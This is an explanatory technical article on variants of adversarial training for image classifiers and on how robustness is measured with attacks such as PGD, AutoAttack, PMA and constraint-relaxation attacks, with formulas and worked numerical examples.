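# Evaluating adversarial robustness across many variants of adversarial training

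## What are adversarial-training variants, and why might one attack cover them all?

Adversarial training is a way to make machine-learning models, especially image classifiers, resistant to inputs deliberately altered to cause mistakes. During training, the model sees such inputs and learns to classify them correctly. Over the past decade, researchers have published dozens of versions, which differ in their loss function, training data, training settings and how they produce the altered inputs. Most come with a figure for how well the resulting model withstands attack. Checking that figure requires attacking the model, and designing a good attack for an unfamiliar method takes skill, so it matters whether one attack works for all the versions or some need their own.

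### Adversarial examples, threat models and robust accuracy

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs, 32 pixels by 32, each showing one of ten kinds of thing, such as a cat, a ship or a truck. Each photograph is stored as 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255, three colour values per pixel. Suppose a classifier correctly labels one of them "cat", and an attacker may raise or lower each number by at most 8. The picture still looks the same to a person, but there is nearly always some combination of these changes that makes an ordinarily trained network label it "dog" or "frog". The altered picture is an adversarial example, which is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model gets it wrong. If x is the picture, y its true class, f the classifier and δ the change, then f(x + δ) ≠ y while the size of δ stays within a budget ε. In this example ε = 8/255 in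 the ℓ∞ norm, which measures a change by its largest single entry. The 8 is divided by 255 because papers usually rescale colour values to run from 0 to 1.

The budget is part of a threat model, which specifies what an attacker wants, what the attacker may change and by how much, and what the attacker knows. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat the threat model as part of the defence, because without one no experiment could contradict the claim that a model is robust. They advise assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works and, in a white-box evaluation, also has the trained weights. They acknowledge that real attackers do not limit themselves to tiny changes in an ℓp norm, but they keep this restriction because it makes robustness well defined and because a model that fails against such a constrained attacker will almost certainly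 fail against a less constrained one.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after an attack. Ideally it would be the share for which no permitted change causes an error, but there are too many changes to check. With 17 possible whole-number values for each of 3,072 entries, the number of permitted versions of a single image has nearly 3,800 digits. Evaluators instead search for a change that causes an error and count the images for which the search finds none. Anyone can verify an adversarial example by running the model on it, but a failed search doesn't prove that none exists. Any real attack therefore gives only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

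The bound can be very loose. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, ran several attacks on one CIFAR-10 model with the same budget. An attack based on the L-BFGS optimisation method left 84.41% of the test pictures correctly classified. Projected gradient descent, which the next few paragraphs explain, left 49.14% after 20 steps and 48.90% after 1,000. Testing with L-BFGS alone would have overstated the model's robust accuracy by at least 35 percentage points.

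For this reason, Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal. It is the claim that no attack succeeds, and the only way to support that claim is to try hard to refute it. They argue that running a well-known attack with its default settings is weak support, because its designers tuned those settings on earlier defences. Some models also show gradient masking, meaning that their gradients mislead gradient-based attacks and make the models look more robust than they are. Against a defence that might do this, evaluators write an adaptive attack, designed for that defence with full knowledge of how it works.

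### The objective, and one training step

The standard form of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote the aim as one problem nested inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

θ stands for the network's weights, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. L is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. The expectation averages over pictures x and their labels y. The attacker's problem, inside the brackets, is to find the permitted change that raises the loss most, and the trainer's problem, outside them, is to choose weights for which even that change does little harm.

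For a neural network nobody can solve either problem exactly, so training alternates between approximate solutions. The usual approximation for the attacker's part is projected gradient descent, or PGD, an attack that repeatedly steps along the gradient of the loss and projects the result back into the permitted region:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

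The gradient ∇ₓL shows whether increasing each colour value would raise or lower the loss. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each entry, α is the step size, and Π is the projection. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 255.

Suppose one colour value in the cat picture is 120, and its permitted range runs from 112 to 128. PGD starts from a random point in the range, say 125. The gradient for this value is positive, so the first step moves it to 127. The gradient is still positive at the second step, which would move the value to 129, but the projection brings it back to 128. By the third step the other 3,071 values have moved as well, so the gradient for this value may have turned negative, in which case the value drops to 126. The attack stops after seven such steps, whether or not the network now gives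 a wrong answer. Training then computes the network's loss on the altered picture with the true label, "cat", and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this loss. The next time the same picture is used, the weights have changed and PGD starts from a new random point.

The weight update treats the altered picture as fixed, so it is not obvious that this procedure makes progress on the nested problem. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies the update by showing that the gradient at the worst-case input gives a valid direction of descent for the whole objective. The theorem's conditions do not quite hold for real networks, because their loss has kinks and PGD finds only an approximately worst input. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge this and rely instead on their observation that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

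### What the variants change

A variant of adversarial training keeps this nested scheme and changes its loss, its training attack, its data or its settings.

The best-known change of loss is TRADES, the method that Zhang and colleagues introduced. Some pictures fool the model even unaltered, and their share is the natural error. Others the model gets right, but they lie so near its decision boundary that a permitted change carries them across, and their share is the boundary error. The two add up to the robust error, and TRADES gives each a term of its own:

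$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[L(f_\theta(x),\, y) \;+\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x),\, f_\theta(x'))\right]$$

The left term is the ordinary training loss on the clean picture. The right term measures how much the network's answer on an altered picture differs from its answer on the clean one, and it doesn't use the true label. Changing the loss also changes the training attack, because PGD now searches for the picture whose answer differs most from the clean answer. This difference is at its minimum at the clean picture, so its gradient there is zero and PGD would be stuck. The algorithm therefore adds a little random noise to the picture before running PGD.

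The factor 1/λ sets how much clean accuracy the trainer gives up for robustness, so a single named variant covers a range of models. On ResNet-18, a common small image network, increasing 1/λ from 1 to 5 raised robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 44.68% to 50.64% and lowered accuracy on clean images from 87.01% to 81.72%.

Zou, Wang and colleagues, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, start from an oddity in the definitions. An adversarial example makes sense only for a picture that the model classifies correctly to begin with, yet adversarial training perturbs all pictures alike. Their method, MART, makes the loss depend on how well the model does on the clean picture. In the notation of *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021), it reads:

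$$L_{\text{MART}} = \mathrm{BCE}(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y) \;+\; \gamma\,\left(1 - f_\theta^{(y)}(x)\right)\,\mathrm{KL}\left(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\right)$$

BCE is a "boosted" cross-entropy, the usual loss plus a penalty on the most probable wrong class. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The factor in the middle contains the probability that the network gives to the true class on the clean picture. With γ = 6, the original setting, the KL term has a weight of 0.6 when that probability is 0.9 and 4.8 when it is 0.2. Training therefore puts more weight on keeping predictions stable for pictures where the network gives the true class a low probability.

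Other variants change how training treats individual pictures. *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training* (2023) lists a few: SAT adjusts each picture's label between passes through the data, GAIRAT weights each picture's loss by a geometric measure, and FAT gives each picture its own number of attack steps. These changes can also be combined. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) uses FAT's early-stopped attack to generate the altered pictures for the MART loss, and calls the combination "FAT for MART". Because losses, attacks and weightings are so easy to combine, a few ideas can produce dozens of published methods.

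Many variants change the training attack to save time. With seven-step PGD, each weight update takes eight forward and backward passes through the network, seven for the attack and one for the update, while ordinary training takes one. The fastest alternative is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single full-size step, x + ε · sgn ∇ₓL. In Pan and Yao's *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), training on CIFAR-10 took about 2,000 seconds with FGSM and about 7,000 with PGD. Training with a single-step attack risks catastrophic overfitting, in which the model suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks.

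Many of the benchmark's more than twenty fast methods are remedies for it. FGSM-RS takes its step from a random starting point, N-FGSM draws the starting noise from a range wider than ε, and GradAlign adds a penalty to the loss when the gradients at neighbouring points point in different directions. FreeAT saves time differently, by replaying each batch of images several times and reusing the gradients.

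Variants also differ in their training data. The robustness term of TRADES uses no labels, so it can be computed on unlabelled photographs. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes robust self-training, in which an ordinarily trained model labels the extra photographs so that both terms of the loss can use them. According to Pan and Yao, leading models on public leaderboards increasingly train on hundreds of millions of synthetic images.

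The remaining differences are in settings, which often can't be inferred from a method's name. Weight averaging keeps a running mean of the weights during training and uses it as the final model; with the decay rate of 0.9995 in Pan and Yao's experiments, each update mixes in 0.05% of the current weights. Methods also differ in their learning-rate schedules and in when training stops. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* compared the code behind TRADES with that of a later study of plain PGD training by Rice and colleagues. The TRADES code set weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, to 2 × 10⁻⁴ and started PGD from Gaussian noise, while the later code used 5 × 10⁻⁴ and uniform noise. The two also ran batch normalisation, a layer that rescales signals inside the network, in different modes while generating the training attacks.

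### Components that act at test time

Every variant of adversarial training produces a set of weights for an ordinary network. The special losses, penalties and training attack are used only during training, so they add no steps to how the finished model classifies an image. Two models with the same architecture, one trained with TRADES and one with MART, perform the same sequence of operations with different weights.

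Many other defences add components that change what the model computes at test time. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) divides most defences into three approaches: training the model on adversarial examples, using a separate classifier to detect and reject suspicious inputs, and "purifying" inputs by removing the perturbation before classification. Detectors and purifiers are added components, as are randomness and unusual activation functions.

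Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) discuss an activation function of this sort in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. The defence, k-Winners-Take-All, replaces the usual activation with one that keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets all others to zero. Even a small change to the input alters which values are among the largest, which makes the network's output jump. The gradient is then a poor guide to where the adversarial examples lie, so PGD misses examples that still exist.

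As a rough test, a defence is a variant of adversarial training if an evaluator needs only its weights to run it, since they fit the standard architecture. If the evaluator also needs the code for an added component, they have to decide how to attack through or around that component. Some published defences combine both, and the evaluator has to make the same decision for them. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences that combine a new component with adversarial training are less robust than adversarial training alone.

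### The claim, and three things it could mean

AutoAdvExBench is a benchmark that measures whether language models can break published defences without help. To build it, Carlini and colleagues narrowed 1,652 candidate papers to 211 that had public code and differed enough from one another. The diversity requirement excluded most variants of adversarial training. They wrote that the dozens of variants differ in details that are interesting for training but "make no difference from an evaluation perspective". They inferred that an attack on any one variant would very probably work on the others, so they aimed to include only one or a few. Their judgement deserves weight because they have broken a great many defences, but they assumed this when selecting papers and did not test it by experiment.

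Tramèr and colleagues had followed a similar rule five years earlier. From papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences, they took one defence per idea, and where they expected two defences to fail in identical situations they kept only one. They broke all thirteen that remained, then reported that some could fail in similar ways after all, so sorting by idea had drawn some distinctions that made no difference to an attacker. The opposite mistake, dropping a defence that would have failed differently or not failed, is worse for someone who wants trustworthy robustness figures. It would also go undetected, because nobody attacks the defences left out.

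The question is difficult partly because "an attack" can mean either a program that makes adversarial examples or the examples themselves. "No difference from an evaluation perspective" could also mean that the variants score alike. These are separate claims, and some have much stronger evidence than others.

On the **same procedure** reading, one attack program gives a sound result for every variant when run afresh on each. This is the most natural reading for AutoAdvExBench, where the task is to write a program that outputs adversarial examples for a given defence. One program could plausibly work for all the variants because a white-box attacker works on the finished network and chooses the loss to attack with, so the loss used in training need not matter.

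Mądry and colleagues provide some evidence on how hard the search is. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The end points were far apart but had nearly the same loss, with no extreme outliers, for both ordinarily and adversarially trained networks. The team conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find perturbations with much higher loss than PGD does.

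However, that evidence comes from their own networks. A variant that trains with a different loss, or with an attack that needs less compute, might shape the loss surface differently, and the conjecture would then need to be checked again. The choice of common attack also matters. Pan and Yao tested their models with both 50-step PGD and AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks in which a picture counts as broken if any one of them succeeds. Under PGD, the fast method FGSM-PGI scored higher than PGD training with weight averaging, 55.82% to 54.17%. Under AutoAttack it scored lower, 49.89% to 50.49%. Both attacks ran without trouble on both models, and an evaluator using only PGD would have ranked the two in the wrong order.

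**Same adversarial examples.** On this stronger reading, images altered to fool one variant also fool the rest, so an evaluator could make one set and reuse it. Adversarial examples are said to transfer when they are made for one model and fool another, but transfer between adversarially trained models is only partial. Mądry and colleagues independently trained a second copy of their CIFAR-10 network with the same method and architecture. The original network was 87.3% accurate without an attack, 50.0% accurate when seven-step PGD attacked it directly, and 64.2% accurate on images that the same attack made using the copy. The transferred images therefore caused about three fifths of the accuracy loss that the direct attack did. So this reading fails even for two networks trained with the same method.

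The loss is larger still between variants. A TRADES model from Zhang and colleagues, with 1/λ = 1, kept 49.14% accuracy under PGD aimed at itself and 70.14% on adversarial images made for a model trained with Mądry's method. Images made for an ordinarily trained network transferred even less well, leaving the TRADES model at 87.60%. None of these images were designed to work on several models at once, and doing so might narrow the gap. As they stand, reused images would make a model look about 14 to 21 points more robust than a direct attack shows it to be.

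Adversarial-training variants differ in robust accuracy, so the choice of variant does matter. Pan and Yao trained all their methods on the same architecture without extra data and ran the same AutoAttack on each. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 37.28% for training with plain FGSM, 44.33% with PGD, and 50.49% with PGD and weight averaging. The last two differ only in the weight-averaging setting, which adds about 1% to the training time.

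A hypothetical example shows how these readings differ. Suppose three variants each classify the same ten unaltered test pictures correctly, and an oracle can identify which pictures have an adversarial example within the budget.

| | Variant A | Variant B | Variant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures with an adversarial example | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Pictures that the common attack breaks | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Measured robust accuracy | 40% | 70% | 70% |
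| True robust accuracy | 40% | 70% | 40% |

The same attack works on both A and B. It finds every picture that can be altered to fool each model, so it correctly gives them different scores. An evaluator who tested only A and assumed B had the same robust accuracy would be wrong by 30 points. Reusing the six altered pictures made for A would also give the wrong score for B. If only one of them fools B, B appears to have a robust accuracy of 90%.

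Variant C has the same true robustness as A, but something in its gradients causes the attack to miss half of the adversarial examples. Its measured score equals B's, so the score alone can't distinguish the two. The oracle would reveal the difference, but an evaluator has no oracle and has to look for other signs that the attack has failed, or try a different attack.

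## How does the standard attack work, and why does it need no tuning?

An evaluator who can't tell variant B from variant C can run several attacks that tend to fail on different models. AutoAttack combines four such attacks and uses the same settings for every model. Croce and Hein introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020) because many published defences failed when other researchers attacked them, and badly chosen attack settings in the original evaluations had often hidden the weakness. They traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and its cross-entropy loss, and designed a replacement for each.

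### Auto-PGD and the step size

Plain PGD needs a step size, and no single value suits every model. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations at seven step sizes between ε/100 and 2ε, on models trained with Mądry's method and with TRADES. The loss levelled off after a few iterations except with extremely small steps, which gave no better results in the end. Extra iterations therefore add little, and PGD can still be a weak attack after 1,000 steps.

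Their replacement, Auto-PGD, leaves the evaluator one choice, the number of iterations. It begins with long steps that explore the whole permitted region and shortens them when progress slows. Each iteration computes

$$z^{k+1} = \Pi\left(x^{k} + \eta^{k}\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(x^{k})\right)$$

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\left(x^{k} + 0.75\,(z^{k+1} - x^{k}) + 0.25\,(x^{k} - x^{k-1})\right)$$

The top line is an ordinary PGD step of size η. The bottom line adds momentum by taking three quarters of that step plus a quarter of the previous move, which reduces the effect of a sudden change in the gradient's sign while the steps are large.

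The initial step size is 2ε, the full width of the permitted range. The colour value in the earlier example starts at 125 and may range from 112 to 128, so ε is 8 and the step size is 16. If the gradient is positive, the first step takes the value to 141, and the projection brings it back to 128. If the gradient then turns negative, a plain step would lead to 112, but momentum changes this to 128 − 0.75 × 16 + 0.25 × 3 = 116.75. This second iteration crosses most of the range, and PGD with the training step size of 2 would need six steps to move the value as far.

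Auto-PGD reviews the step size at checkpoints, which it places at fixed fractions p of the total number of iterations:

$$p_0 = 0,\qquad p_1 = 0.22,\qquad p_{j+1} = p_j + \max\left(p_j - p_{j-1} - 0.03,\; 0.06\right)$$

In a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The long first interval gives the attack time to explore, and the shorter later intervals let the step size shrink quickly. The checkpoints are set as fractions of the run's length, so in a run of 1,000 iterations the attack explores for the first 220. The loss then rises more slowly than in a short run but ends higher.

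At a checkpoint, Auto-PGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss (16 or fewer of the first 22 steps). It also halves the step size if the best loss so far has not improved since the last checkpoint, unless it already halved the step size at that checkpoint. This second rule catches cycles, such as a loss that repeatedly rises for three steps and falls all the way back on the fourth. That loss rises on 75% of steps, which is enough to pass the first test, but its best value does not improve.

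After each halving, the search returns to the point with the highest loss so far, which is a sensible place to start because short steps explore only a small neighbourhood. If every checkpoint up to iteration 93 triggers a halving, the step size falls from 16 to 0.125.

To test whether the schedule could replace tuning, Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD, with and without momentum at three step sizes each, on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. Using cross-entropy, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. This is a demanding comparison because the best of six is in effect a version tuned to each model. On most of the models where Auto-PGD lost, a constant step of 2ε worked best. Steps this long make PGD behave like a random search guided by the gradient, and their success suggests that the defence has made the loss surface unsuitable for ordinary gradient steps.

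Auto-PGD lowered average robust accuracy across the 43 models only slightly, from 54.84% with the best single PGD setting to 54.00%. Changing the loss as well lowered it to 48.53%, so the loss mattered much more than the step size.

### Why cross-entropy can fail

Before a network outputs probabilities, it computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. If z_i is the logit of class i, its probability p_i is e^{z_i} divided by the sum of these exponentials over all classes. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then

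$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i$$

An attack that follows this gradient lowers the true class's logit with weight 1 − p_y and raises each wrong class's logit with weight p_i. If the network is almost certain of the true class, all these weights are close to zero. An ℓ∞ attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so this would be harmless in exact arithmetic, but a computer can round very small entries to zero.

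Suppose a four-class network outputs the logits (4, 2, 1, 0) for a picture whose true class is the first. Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant never changes the predicted class, because their order stays the same. The table shows how this scaling affects the attack in single precision, the number format networks usually use. The last column gives the replacement loss, DLR.

| Logits | Probability of the true class | Weight on the true class | Weight on the runner-up | DLR |
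|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2, 1, 0) | 0.831 | −0.169 | 0.112 | −2/3 |
| (40, 20, 10, 0) | rounds to 1 | 0 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | −2/3 |
| (400, 200, 100, 0) | rounds to 1 | 0 | 0 | −2/3 |

With the largest logits, the runner-up class has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷. Single precision can't represent positive numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero. Every entry of the gradient is then zero, and so is its sign, which means PGD never moves from its starting point and an evaluator would record the model as very robust.

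Croce and Hein found this on a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues. Nearly every entry of the model's cross-entropy gradient was zero, and simply dividing its logits by a constant made PGD far more effective. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) identifies two sources of error, rounding and underflow, which correspond to the zeros in the middle and bottom rows of the table. It keeps an exponential loss but adds a scaling factor chosen to minimise these errors, and reports stronger attacks than with cross-entropy or DLR on three small-image datasets.

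An older alternative, the Carlini–Wagner loss, is the largest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the true class. It avoids the exponentials and is positive exactly when the network is wrong, but it still grows with the logits, so an extreme rescaling could in principle disturb it too.

### The difference-of-logits ratio

The difference-of-logits ratio, or DLR, removes the scale by dividing one gap between logits by another:

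$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{i \neq y} z_i \;-\; z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. For logits (4, 2, 1, 0), the loss is (2 − 4)/(4 − 1) = −2/3, and multiplying the logits by 100 gives −200/300, the same value. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the loss either. DLR lies between −1 and 0 while the network answers correctly, and becomes positive only when a wrong class has the largest logit.

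The third-largest logit also affects the direction of the attack. Raising the runner-up from 2 to 3 in the example lifts the loss from −2/3 to −1/3, whereas raising the third class from 1 to 2 lowers it to −1. Maximising DLR therefore favours changes that bring one wrong class's logit close to the true class's and keep the others lower.

In Croce and Hein's tests, the Carlini–Wagner loss did up to 21 percentage points worse than DLR on individual models and never more than 5 points better. With plain PGD, the two losses had almost the same average. DLR's advantage is that it fails less badly, which matters more when nobody will adjust the attack to the model.

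AutoAttack uses a targeted form of DLR, which tries to raise one chosen wrong class t above the true class:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\right)}$$

The new denominator keeps the loss from becoming constant when t is the third-ranked class. With the old denominator, whenever the network answered correctly, the numerator and denominator would differ only in sign, so the loss would be −1 and its gradient would be zero. With the new one, the example gives −3/3.5, or about −0.86, and this value changes with the picture.

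The attack runs once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the clean picture. On CIFAR-10 that covers every wrong class, while on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes, it covers fewer than 1% of them. Any wrong answer counts as a success, including one in a class other than the target. Aiming at each class in turn makes the search try directions that an untargeted attack might never take. On 35 of 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, nine targeted runs left lower robust accuracy than five untargeted runs from random starting points. (CIFAR-100 is CIFAR-10's counterpart with 100 classes.)

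### FAB and Square

FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, is one of the other two attacks in AutoAttack. It looks for the smallest change that causes an error. At each iteration, it treats the logits as linear around the current point to estimate the distance to the boundary with the target class. For an ℓ∞ budget, the estimated distance is the gap between the two classes' logits divided by the sum of the absolute values of the entries in the gap's gradient. If the gap is 2 and the sum is 100, changing every colour value by 0.02 in the right direction should close the gap. FAB moves the point to the estimated boundary while pulling it towards the original picture, and keeps the closest adversarial example it finds. An adversarial change of 0.02, about 5/255, would count as a success under a budget of 8/255.

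Multiplying the logits by 100 multiplies both the gap between them and its gradient by 100, so FAB's estimated distance to the decision boundary stays the same. But FAB still depends on gradients, so a defence such as k-Winners-Take-All can make it miss adversarial examples, as it does with PGD.

Square doesn't use gradients. It chooses a random square in the image, changes the colour values inside it, runs the model, and keeps the change if the loss improves. The squares start large and shrink as the search continues. Misleading gradients can't affect this attack because it only compares the network's outputs.

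Square searches inefficiently on models with informative gradients. In Croce and Hein's evaluation of the CIFAR-10 model trained with Mądry's method, robust accuracy was 53.10% under Square and 44.28% under targeted Auto-PGD. Square is more useful on models whose gradients are uninformative. In *Less is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues attacked four models on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with different combinations of AutoAttack's components. On a k-Winners-Take-All network, the three gradient-based attacks together succeeded 75.6% of the time, and adding Square raised this to 86.5%. On the three adversarially trained models, adding both FAB and Square broke at most two more pictures.

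### Scoring, cost and fixed settings

Since one success among the four attacks is enough to break a picture, AutoAttack's score is a per-image worst case. It can be well below the score of the best single attack, as this made-up example with five correctly classified pictures shows:

| | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture 1 | broken | broken | broken | broken | broken |
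| Picture 2 | broken | broken | survives | survives | broken |
| Picture 3 | survives | broken | broken | survives | broken |
| Picture 4 | survives | survives | survives | broken | broken |
| Picture 5 | survives | survives | survives | survives | survives |
| Robust accuracy | 60% | 40% | 60% | 60% | 20% |

Targeted Auto-PGD is the best single attack and leaves 40% of the pictures unbroken. The combined score is 20%, because Square breaks a picture that the other three miss. Averaging the four scores would give 55%, which makes no sense as an estimate because an adversarial example is valid even if every other attack failed to find it. Adding a weak attack takes time but cannot otherwise make the evaluation worse.

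On real models trained with ordinary variants of adversarial training, the attacks mostly succeed on the same images, so the gap is much smaller. All four attacks together reduced the Mądry model's accuracy to 44.04%, a quarter of a percentage point lower than targeted Auto-PGD alone.

The budget is also fixed. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy runs once for 100 iterations. Targeted Auto-PGD and FAB each run for 100 iterations on each of the nine targets, or 900 per attack. Square may run the model up to 5,000 times. The attacks run in that order, each only on the pictures that the earlier ones failed to break, which saves time without changing the score.

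AutoAttack runs all its attacks in full on any image the model keeps classifying correctly, so more robust models take longer to test. Pan, Wu and colleagues report in *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* that AutoAttack needs about 115 and 177 hours on one GPU for the two leading CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores models with AutoAttack.

AutoAttack is called "parameter-free" because the evaluator doesn't have to tune it for each model. Some of its values are fixed, such as the momentum of 0.75, the initial period of 22% of the iterations and the nine target classes. Auto-PGD sets its step size from ε, the number of iterations and the progress of the loss. The DLR loss adjusts for the scale of the logits. If one of AutoAttack's attacks fails on a model, another may succeed.

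Croce and Hein used the same parameter values for every dataset, norm and deterministic model in their study, and AutoAttack lowered the published robust accuracy in nearly every case. They recommended it as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack. They changed the settings only for models with random components, where they averaged 20 gradients per step, used untargeted losses, cut Square to 1,000 iterations and left out FAB. An evaluator therefore has to know whether the model has random components.

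### Single attacks that approach the ensemble's strength

Much of the later work aims to match AutoAttack's scores with less computation. An early method, from *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022), stops attacking the images that look hardest to break and adapts its starting directions to the model. More recent attacks also change the loss, the choice of targets or the region they search.

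*Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, ESANN 2026) proposes the smallest change. Al-Najjar and Jelasity wanted to get the strength of nine targeted runs from one untargeted run. Auto-PGD computes an initial gradient before its main loop. Their Variant A uses cross-entropy for that gradient and DLR afterward. Swapping the two losses gave a weaker attack on every model where they tried it. This fits the formulas, since cross-entropy involves all the classes and can suggest a broad initial direction, while DLR concentrates on the strongest rival class.

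Variant A+ adds a few steps in between that push the picture away from its tenth-ranked class, which on CIFAR-10 is the least likely one. The attack recomputes that class at every step and switches to ordinary DLR once the choice settles down. On a CIFAR-10 model with the WideResNet-28-10 architecture, the results were:

| Attack | Robust accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 70.28% | 272 s |
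| Auto-PGD, untargeted DLR | 68.23% | 276 s |
| Variant A | 67.67% | 276 s |
| Variant A+ | 67.44% | 275 s |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 67.29% | 1,938 s |

Variant A+ came within 0.2 points of the targeted attack on eleven of twelve models. On the twelfth, a network that reads house numbers, it was 0.70 points behind.

The probability margin attack, or PMA, changes the loss throughout. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, maximise p_max − p_y, the probability of the likeliest wrong class minus that of the true class. They show that its gradient is a weighted sum of two familiar ones:

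$$\nabla_x (p_{\max} - p_y) = p_y\,\nabla_x(-\log p_y) + p_{\max}\,\nabla_x(\log p_{\max})$$

The first term of the sum is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient, which raises all the wrong classes, and the second raises only the strongest wrong class. For logits (4, 2, 1, 0), their weights are 0.83 and 0.11, so the attack starts by mainly raising all the wrong classes, then focuses on one as that class gains probability. PMA also uses only half of the loss for its first 25 steps, either raising p_max or lowering p_y, and uses both halves for the remaining 75.

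Across 29 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, PMA's robust accuracy was never more than 0.37 points above AutoAttack's, and on CIFAR-10 PMA took about 3% as long. However, the probability margin lacks DLR's protection against large logits. With logits of (400, 200, 100, 0), the loss is −1 and, as with cross-entropy, its computed gradient is zero. Xie and colleagues chose their targets from leading adversarially trained models, so their results support PMA as a quick test for that family but provide little evidence about defences that inflate their logits.

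Pan and colleagues (AAAI 2025) change the permitted region itself. Their constraint-relaxation (CR) attack temporarily allows changes larger than ε to try to get past places where a bounded search would be stuck. It works in intervals of 30 steps and halves its step size α at the start of each. With ε = 8, the first interval has α = 4. For ten steps the attack may change each colour value by up to 12, and then the limit returns to 8. Two thirds of the way through the interval, the limit briefly drops to 4, which pulls the picture back towards the original, and then returns to 8. After every step the attack clips a copy of the picture to the original limit and tests that copy, so any adversarial example it reports obeys that limit.

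The CR attack also first runs PGD and then targets the wrong classes that are most probable on the resulting image, whereas AutoAttack ranks them on the clean image. The number of targets grows only with the logarithm of the number of classes. The attack repeats up to five times, and from the second attempt on it keeps only images that the model came close to misclassifying.

The CR attack left lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on 95 of 105 RobustBench models. Pan and colleagues also compared the two attacks picture by picture on two CIFAR-10 models. On one model, the CR attack broke 18 pictures that AutoAttack missed and missed none that AutoAttack broke. On the other, it broke 15 that AutoAttack missed and missed five that AutoAttack broke. When they reran AutoAttack on the 18 pictures with 100 random seeds, ten survived every time. Most of the difference is therefore systematic, but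 18 pictures out of 10,000 is only 0.18 percentage points.

The attack is named after its relaxation, but the relaxation adds only a little to its strength. Removing it and changing nothing else raised robust accuracy by 0.12 to 0.27 points on six models, and the attack was still within 0.1 points of AutoAttack. Most of the attack's strength comes from the margin loss, the choice of targets and the shrinking steps.

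The computation figures are harder to interpret. Pan and colleagues report 38 times fewer forward passes and 16 times fewer backward passes than AutoAttack. On one of the two CIFAR-10 models, they report that the CR attack averaged 62 backward passes per picture. But 67.55% of the pictures survived, and every survivor goes through at least 150 backward passes in the published pseudocode, so the survivors alone would bring the average above 100. The code may skip more pictures than the pseudocode does, or the average may cover something else. The attack probably needs much less computation than AutoAttack, but the exact factor is uncertain.

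The CR attack and a PMA-based ensemble both improve most on AutoAttack on the same CIFAR-10 model, which mixes the outputs of two classifiers. The CR attack's reduction there is 0.71 points, the largest among the 30 CIFAR-10 models that Pan and colleagues list. Xie and colleagues combined PMA with 16 other attacks and went 0.99 points below AutoAttack on that model, but at most 0.18 points below it on their other nine CIFAR-10 models. Mixing outputs adds a component to the model, but the CR attack's next-largest reduction, 0.52 points, is on GAIRAT, which only reweights pictures during training. A training-only change therefore does not guarantee that AutoAttack's bound will be equally tight.

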